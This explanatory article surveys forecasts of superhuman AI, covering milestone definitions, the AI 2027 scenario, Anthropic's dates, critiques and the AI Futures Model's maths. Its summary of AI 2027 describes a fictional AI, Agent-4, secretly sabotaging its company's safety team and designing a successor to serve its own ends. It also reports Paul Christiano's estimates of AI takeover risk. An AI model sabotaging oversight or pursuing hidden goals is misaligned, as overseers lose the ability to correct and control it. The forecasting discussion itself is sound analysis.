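# When AI Might Surpass Human Thinking, and What Losing First Place Would Do to People

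## What it would mean for AI to surpass human thinking

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating a text, writing a program or proving a theorem. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have asked whether and when such systems will think better than people in every area, and how people would react. Humans have cognitive primacy, which means they are the most capable thinkers known, and nobody has experienced the loss of that position. Both questions drew new attention in November 2026, when several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates much earlier, some of them to 2027.

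"Surpassing human thinking" can mean very different things. The narrowest is beating everyone at a single task, as a pocket calculator does at long division and a chess program does at chess. Beating the best specialists across a whole field, such as software engineering, is harder because a field contains many kinds of task, and some of them, such as deciding which problem deserves a year's work, have no set answer to check against. Forecasters give special weight to AI research because an AI that does it better than people can help build its own successor, which then does the research better still. They call this loop recursive self-improvement. A broader meaning is surpassing people at all desk work, which covers everything a person can do through a computer, and the broadest is surpassing them at every cognitive task.

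Forecasters whose dates lie years apart are often predicting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), lists several events that people may have in mind: the first system with a given ability, the first large effects in the physical world, AI having taken over AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The choice of event can move a date by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. Definitions explain only some of the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training,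 in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### The main milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most familiar term, roughly means AI that matches or beats skilled people at most cognitive work. Definitions vary so much that the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, mostly avoids the term and uses narrower milestones: Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher, Top-Expert-Dominating AI and superintelligence. The AI company Anthropic prefers "powerful AI", which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses AGI but defines it by a strict test for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular poll of AI scientists,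 industry leaders, economists and practised forecasters.

| Milestone | What it covers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Coding at an AI company | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI research | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
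| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good as top human experts; able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Further above the best humans than the best humans are above the median professional, by a factor of two |
| Powerful AI | Most fields | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner; works alone for days or weeks; runs as millions of copies |
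| AGI, as LEAP defines it | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Beats the 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |

The tests for AC and SAR are forced choices. For AC, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, ask whether the leading company would rather give up its software engineers or its use of AI for coding. A company could reach AC on this test and still keep every engineer, since engineers who work with AI may well get more done than AI alone. Both milestones also concern work inside an AI company, so people in other jobs, such as doctors and tax advisers, might not notice any change when either one is reached.

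Under the AI Futures Project's criteria, a system qualifies as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the US do remotely. The project imagines dropping the system into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system need not automate all these jobs at the same time, because there may not be enough computers to run that many copies, but it must be able to automate any tenth of them using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

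For superintelligence, the group also requires the AI to beat the best human by a set margin. It measures both in standard deviations (the usual statistical unit of spread) above the median professional. The AI's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. If the best human at some task is 4 standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence must be 8 above that, at 12. This figure only defines "much better than the best humans", since no exam could measure such a score.

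Amodei's definition covers numbers and speed as well as skill. Powerful AI can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and it has no body but can direct laboratory equipment or robots. The machines that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In advice to the US government, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. On the web page announcing that advice, the company wrote more firmly that it expected them in late 2026 or early 2027. This difference is easily lost when others repeat the date. Amodei later wrote less definitely that powerful AI was perhaps one or two years away and perhaps considerably further.

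LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than TED-AI in one respect and harder in others. The AI has to beat a professional who is better than nine in ten colleagues, whereas TED-AI has to match the very best. But it has to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the milestone. It also has to be on sale at a tolerable price. The panel's question adds the condition that more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. The median expert on the panel gives 2050 as the year when all these conditions will be met, assuming that this happens this century.

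Even a single team gives different odds for different milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work down. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast is a spread of chances over many years, which statisticians call a probability distribution. Anyone who quotes a single date has picked one point out of that spread, and there is more than one way to pick. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose someone holds the following, entirely made-up, views about some milestone:

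| Period | Chance that it happens then | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 22% | 22% |
| 2028 | 17% | 39% |
| 2029 | 13% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 80% |
| 2036–2050 | 12% | 92% |
| After 2050 | 8% | 100% |

This person considers 2027 the most likely single year, which makes it the mode, but gives it less than a 25% chance. The running total passes 50% during 2029, so 2029 is the median. The average date would fall in the 2030s because the few late possibilities are so far off. Statisticians call this shape right-skewed, meaning that on a chart most of the probability is near the present and a long tail extends to the right.

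Forecasts about AI tend to have a long tail of late dates because the event cannot happen before today but might be many decades away. The AI Futures Project adds that it expects growth in computing power and the number of researchers to slow over time, so if progress is not quick, the remaining probability is spread over many years. Eli Lifland's own forecast for the automation of coding, published with the group's model in December 2025, gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, five years later, and 90% by 2085, more than fifty years after that.

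People confuse the mode of a forecast with its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the year as a plain prediction. Seven months later, the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication and that their medians had been somewhat later.

### Early forecasts

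The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, found the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play this game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The game tests how closely a machine resembles a person, so a machine that is better than people at something has to hide it. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the machine takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and then gives the wrong sum.

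Turing also expected the idea to hurt. The paper discusses an objection called "Heads in the Sand", which holds that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we had better hope they are impossible. Turing traced it to the wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and suspected that this wish was strongest in intellectual people, who value the power of thinking more than others do. Turing thought the objection did not need refuting and that "consolation would be more appropriate." A year later, Turing went beyond the claim that machines could resemble human thinkers, and thought it probable that once they began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (reprinted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

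The forecasts with the earliest dates still rely on a mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen. His expectation that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up better, since today's leading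 systems are very large artificial neural networks.

In *Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He gave specific dates because, as he admitted, enthusiasts had been promising such machines for thirty years, and he wanted to avoid a prediction that could be postponed indefinitely.

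Others based their forecasts on when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. The AI Futures Project has collected these forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029 in 1999 and has kept to that date since. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has given even odds of it arriving by 2028 since 2001. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra refined the method by estimating how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to a brain. Her median estimate was 2050 for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

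Mid-century was a common central estimate at that time. Sarma and colleagues found that over the next five years, expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all shifted towards earlier dates. By early 2026, the central estimates from the markets and models were in the 2030s. Agreement between separate methods gives these forecasts some support, but Sarma and colleagues warn that all the methods have serious weaknesses and that hardly any such forecasts have come due, so we don't yet know how well calibrated they are.

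### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is now ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others. AI systems have settled mathematical problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, often completing software tasks on their own that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do worse on open-ended work, where there is no quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one. One example is research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. Lifland and colleagues fitted their model to the latest evidence on the speed of AI progress. Its middle estimate was that AI had about the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, whereas SAR requires the taste of the best researchers.

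The public can judge only part of this, because the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they have released, and use them in their own research. Outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose and on the few evaluators they let in. One of these, METR, is an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. After a look inside Anthropic, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Its evaluators would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues name METR's estimate as the biggest single reason they moved their forecasts to 2027.

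## The forecast of superhuman AI by 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, made 2027 well known as a date for superhuman AI. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and in 2021 he had written a similar story about the years up to 2026, which got a surprising amount right. Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, and Alexander, a popular blogger, turned the team's material into readable prose. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wrote the scenario because they knew of no good one that followed events all the way through.

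### The scenario, step by step

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind.

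| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Early agents | Order food or add up a spreadsheet, unreliably | Not given |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-defined coding problems fast; bad at even simple long tasks | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the best research engineers; research taste better than a quarter of OpenBrain's scientists | 3x |
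| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Writes code better than any human | 4x |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50x |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | In AI research, twice as far above the best human as that person is above a typical OpenBrain scientist | Not given |

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. The forecast's dates depend on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system speeds up the development of the next.

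The loop begins with code because a company can set its AI large numbers of programming exercises and mark them automatically by running tests. By March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate with 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because extra programmers bring diminishing returns when the company still has to wait for experiments to run and needs people to choose them. The team estimates that this speedup only roughly doubles the pace of progress overall, since about half of that progress has historically come from more computing power.

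The jump from 4x to 50x within six months requires AI to acquire research taste. OpenBrain uses its many new programmers to build training exercises for this skill. In one type of exercise, a thousand copies of the AI get some computers, an internet connection and a research problem, and they score higher for more impressive results. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at about 50 times human speed and making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The timetable is most vulnerable at the step where AI acquires research taste. The team explains that taste lags behind coding because feedback on research is slow and data is scarce, and the forecast depends on overcoming both obstacles in half a year.

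In the scenario, most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful by June 2027, and some unknowingly do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. The best researchers still add some judgement, but when they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply with a report showing that they tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. These researchers work longer and longer hours because they know that "these are the last few months that their labor matters."

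OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and the story splits into two endings. In the one the forecasters wrote first, a committee of managers and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs Agent-5 to serve its own ends. The other ending, in which people slow down, is more hopeful. The forecast of superintelligence by the end of 2027 therefore comes from the ending in which nobody stops. The forecasters call much of the story guesswork and say their uncertainty grows substantially for anything after 2026.

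### How the authors' own dates moved

Even at publication, the story's timeline was faster than its authors expected. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and that the others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly in about four out of five possible futures.

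The two main forecasters' medians for AGI, by which they mean TED-AI, are on record in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
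| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts to later dates after publication. Lifland cited corrections to the team's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

Newspapers including the Guardian, the Independent and the Washington Post exaggerated the change. They compared the old forecast's single most likely year, 2027, with a date from the team's new model that was close to a median. The model's website also showed Lifland's settings by default, and several papers reported the resulting date as Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

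Then, in April 2026, the forecasters moved their dates earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months and now thought it was doubling every four. He had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. After seeing what Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he lowered that to one year.

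In August Lifland and colleagues described their forecasts as little changed, but Kokotajlo's had moved more than that suggests, from mid-2028 to November 2027. Lifland's was now January 2030. The team also agreed that all its dates would from then on assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, only some members had allowed for the chance that governments would slow it down.

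In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their SAR forecast to 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, had given SAR only even odds of arriving before 2029. The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so someone who thinks companies or governments will impose one could accept all these numbers and still expect no SAR in 2027.

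The authors moved their forecasts later than 2027, but they did so publicly, gave reasons, and made a smaller change than the headlines implied. They began moving back toward 2027 in April, seven months before METR's report, so the report did not prompt the return. By August, Kokotajlo already expected Automated Coder in 2027. The retreat also looks small compared with the earlier change in Lifland's estimate, which fell by almost thirty years between 2021 and April 2025.

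The critics' stronger objection is that the numbers are unstable. Kokotajlo's dates reversed direction twice within two years. In August, even the team's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as METR's estimate implies it did. It is sensible to revise a forecast after something that unlikely happens, but the new dates could move just as far again. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 by default. He thinks many were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

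### Anthropic's prediction

Before the team published its forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. More computing power and better algorithms had taken OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years. He projected both trends forward and expected another leap of that size by 2027.

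In March 2025, Anthropic officially stated that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It attributed this view to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but Amodei had written more cautiously that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and could also take much longer. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held a similar view. In early 2026, Amodei gave a looser estimate, in which the earliest arrival was one or two years away, between early 2027 and early 2028.

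One of Amodei's narrower forecasts gives some idea of how to read these dates. In March 2025 he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, judged that autumn that the 90% forecast had not come true, although the details were complicated. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so Amodei was right about the direction but expected the change too soon. Greenblatt also doubts that the share of code AI writes is very informative. When AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's finished code, staff there reported that it made them only 20–40% faster.

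OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in 2025 that the company was planning for automated AI research, a narrower achievement than superhuman AI, by March 2028. He added that such dates might be quite wrong.

### Greenblatt's case against early 2027

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance. He still thought AI at least this capable was more likely than not within ten years. To see what the prediction required, he assumed that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027 and worked backwards, compressing the timeline of *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length. On that path, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. It would take over research engineering in December 2026 and all of AI research in February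 2027.

Greenblatt expected much less. His middle forecast for the end of 2026 was that AI would make engineers about 1.75 times as fast and would typically manage tasks that take people nearly a day. He based this mainly on the trend in METR's time horizons. If that trend continued to the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour test task and an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour one. He guessed that these lengths would be about half as long for real work inside an AI company, which is messier than a test. To take over engineering entirely, AI would have to handle projects that last months.

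He also doubted that AI's help with research would close the gap soon enough. Engineering is only one part of AI research, so making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. A breakthrough could still disrupt the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large come about once a decade.

Greenblatt expected further delay even if the trend reached month-long tasks. METR compares AI with good engineers, but full automation requires beating the best ones at the hardest tasks, and AI often takes more than a year to get from the first level to the second. The last few skills might be especially hard to train. Once AI can do all the engineering, it could take another one to four years to outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

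The argument from the trend is weaker than it was. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt assumed that time horizons double every 170 days, which put reliable month-long tasks four years, or between eight and nine doublings, away. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted in April 2026, the same number of doublings takes just under three years, which moves the date from 2029 to the middle of 2028. That is still more than a year after Anthropic's date.

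METR's report did more to weaken Greenblatt's claim that AI's help would add little in the near term. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Greenblatt had linked a speed-up of that size to engineers working at ten times their normal speed, which he did not expect in 2026. Either Anthropic's engineers have sped up far more than he expected, AI speeds up research in ways his calculation left out, or METR's estimate, which has a wide margin of error, is too high.

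Nothing has yet refuted Greenblatt's arguments about the last few skills and the gap between engineering and everything else, because no company has announced that it has fully automated its engineering. Greenblatt also wrote in advance how he would change his mind. If engineers were three times as fast by June 2026 and AI usually succeeded at tasks lasting several weeks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%. Progress fell between his forecast and that faster path. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding about twice as fast, and Greenblatt's own estimate for all AI research labour was 1.7 times. By his rule, the evidence up to the summer left Anthropic's date unlikely, but the rule did not cover anything like METR's November report. Even the forecast that followed that report puts SAR, an easier milestone than powerful AI, at some point in 2027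 rather than at the start of the year. Greenblatt will count the prediction as failed if AI is clearly not capable enough by the start of July 2027.

### Paul Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano has perhaps the most unusual position of those who named an early date in November 2026. He heads the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI do what people intend, and formerly led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Earlier, at OpenAI, he helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He had recently joined OpenAI's board when he gave the interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), but he was speaking as a private citizen.

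Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues on its current path without slowing. He uses the term for systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. His estimate is near the bottom of the range that Lifland and colleagues give for TED-AI.

The press mostly reported a different number, Christiano's estimate of the risk that AI takes power from humanity. He puts this risk nearer 10% than 1% over the next year, and significantly above 10% if companies go ahead at full speed without precautions that slow them down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that his three-year estimate approaches 50% if the companies take no proactive steps. These estimates depend on both when superintelligence will come and whether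 people could control it, so someone could agree with his one-in-three forecast and reject his 10% risk estimate.

Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of this work, as quoted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He argues that if a company built something dangerous now and held it back, it would probably leak or be stolen, and the company would then find it very hard to slow down.

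### The suspicion of salesmanship

Many people discount early dates because the companies that announce them have something to sell. This suspicion is reasonable, since a chief executive who says that AI will soon match Nobel Prize winners gives investors a reason to fund enormous data centres and governments a reason to listen, and loses little if the prediction fails. People can also be biased without being dishonest. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast. Kokotajlo estimated that it made coding twice as fast, and Lifland and colleagues think that the staff probably overestimate the effect.

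Forecasters outside the companies who predict early dates also have interests. Jonas Vollmer, a member of the AI Futures Project, works for a venture capital firm that invested early in Anthropic, as Alexander disclosed when he introduced the scenario. People who campaign for AI safety get more attention when the danger seems close.

But salesmanship is a poor explanation for some of these forecasts, because people trying to sell AI would be unlikely to call for a slowdown. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in a very public split, and he and his colleagues responded to their own November forecast by calling for AI companies to pause or substantially slow their most advanced work. Christiano, who sits on the board of one of those companies, wants much the same. Anthropic also deserves some credit, as Greenblatt says, for publishing a prediction that events can prove wrong.

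The AI Futures Project gives a small weight in its own forecasts to what AI company researchers say. It notes that many other researchers expect later dates, but reasons that if nobody at the AI companies thought coding could be automated by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it won't be. Some of them do expect an early date, so that should count slightly in its favour.

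## How the 2027 date is calculated

The AI Futures Project calculates its dates in two steps. A mathematical model turns measurements of today's AI into a spread of possible dates, and each forecaster then adjusts that spread using their own judgement. The shift can be large. In April 2025, the model's median for a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly harder to reach than Automated Coder, was December 2028. Lifland put his own median in 2030 to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026 he still considered 2030 the better estimate.

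### The April 2025 model and titotal's critique

The April 2025 model projected when METR's time horizon would reach the task length the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need to handle. A companion method started from AI's scores on a set of research-engineering tasks and added time for the skills those tasks leave out.

The result depended heavily on the shape of the projection. If every doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the last, growth is exponential. The forecasters gave a lot of weight to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that each further doubling should require fewer new skills, since someone who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one.

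That 10% has a drastic effect. Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months. The next takes 4.5 months, the one after that about 4, and all the doublings there could ever be add up to 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. By then the time horizon would be infinite, wherever it had started. The table shows how long two imaginary AIs would need to reach month-long tasks (167 working hours):

| Time horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
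|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| 1 second | 96 months | 43 months |

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal went through the model's code and raised a central objection that the faster curve produced early dates almost by itself, so evidence about what AI could do had little influence on them. In the table, starting with an AI 3,600 times worse delays its arrival by 59 months on the ordinary curve but only 16 months on the fast one. Titotal also suspected that the scenario had spread widely because it paired a gripping story with research that looked rigorous.

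Lifland welcomed the critique, corrected errors in the model, and apologised for putting a revised version online without announcing it. The revised version's two methods gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, but it still gave a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027. The objection titotal raised about the curve itself has lasted. A year later, Lifland and colleagues wrote that one of the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons is that people strongly disagree about how fast the trend bends upwards, which can lead to vastly different dates.

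### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model that forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old model had. The group attributed much of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

The new model tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power a company uses to train an AI with the efficiency of its methods. If a company uses four times as much computing power, and its new methods need only a third as much to get the same result, its effective compute grows twelvefold. Researchers use this measure to compare better methods and added computing power on the same scale.

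In the model, programmers and AI together produce coding labour. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. The experiments yield better methods, which become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Better methods and more training raise effective compute, which makes the AI better at coding and improves its research taste. The improved AI then contributes to the next round of experiments. The model uses separate projections for growth in staff and computing power.

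| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Projected staff and computing power; how much coding AI does at each level of effective compute; the level that AC requires | The date of AC |
| Automating research taste | How fast AI's taste improves with effective compute; how far the best researchers are above the median one | The date of SAR |
| Feedback after that | How much each improvement helps AI research, set against how much harder the next one is to find | The dates of TED-AI and superintelligence |

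The forecasters estimate these inputs and run the model many times with values drawn from a range. In the second stage, they all think that progress would be around four times as fast with a top researcher's taste as with a median researcher's. They differ more on how quickly AI's taste improves. Kokotajlo's figure is about 30% higher than Lifland's, so the same growth in effective compute takes AI further towards SAR in Kokotajlo's version.

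In the third stage, each advance speeds up the next only if AI gets better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. In August 2026 the team added a missing step, which slowed this stage. A company that discovers a better method has to train a new model before it benefits, and this delay makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to treating the path from SAR to TED-AI as more of the same research. People who expect later dates often think that AI will need data from fields outside AI research, and that collecting it will take time. Measuring how fast a company automates its own research can't show whether they are right.

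The model's complexity is also open to question. In a note that METR published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa cut the model down to eight inputs and estimated that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. This much simpler version gave a similar answer, since 2032 lies between the medians for TED-AI that Kokotajlo and Lifland held at the time. All three estimates predate the acceleration of the following months.

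### Extrapolating uplift

To date the first stage, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute AC requires. The team first based this on time horizons, but nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AI that could replace every programmer, or whether any finite one does. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods. One uses AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

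An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the method subtracts 1 and tracks only the extra output. It assumes that this extra output doubles at regular intervals. Suppose uplift is 2x today, the doubling time is six months and AC requires 5x. The extra output is now 1 and has to reach 4, which takes two doublings, or one year. In general:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

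Kokotajlo's estimates in August were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x. The extra output has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time moves the date as follows:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Why someone might choose it | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4x | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
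| Uplift now is 1.7x | Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research labour | August 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04x | Low end of an experiment by METR | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | Trend in Anthropic's staff surveys, adjusted | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32x | Middle value in the full model | September 2028 |

The uplift that AC requires has little effect on the date, although it looks like the least certain input. Raising it from 20x to 32x delays the date by less than four months, because growth is so fast by then. A low estimate of today's uplift changes the date far more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound because METR thought its result was too low, since people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in an experiment where they might have to work without it.

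The doubling time is based mostly on Anthropic employees' estimates of their own uplift. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the extra output grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Part of that jump came from one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for it lengthens the doubling time to three and a half months. If employees overestimate their uplift by a similar amount each time, the growth rate still holds. Kokotajlo still chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

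With Kokotajlo's inputs, the full model gave almost the same date whether it used time horizons, uplift or revenue. This struck Kokotajlo, who became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to all three methods and all three use the same projection of effective compute. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but concedes that it may have unconsciously favored inputs that fit its existing views.

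In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared their own scenario's numbers with events. They found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to 75%. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This check doesn't rely on a theory of how AI improves, but its result depends on which numbers are averaged. AI's speed-up of research was much further behind the scenario than the other measures, partly because the team had since lowered its estimate of that speed-up for early 2025.

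### From a twofold pace to 1.7x

The pace that METR reported in November comes from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year and, from October 2025, gained about 29 a year, 1.9 times as fast.

Lifland and colleagues derive their 1.7x from this pace by counting only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, and adding that to the normal pace of 1 gives 1.72. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for the lowest pace that would not have surprised METR's evaluators and 2.6 for the highest.

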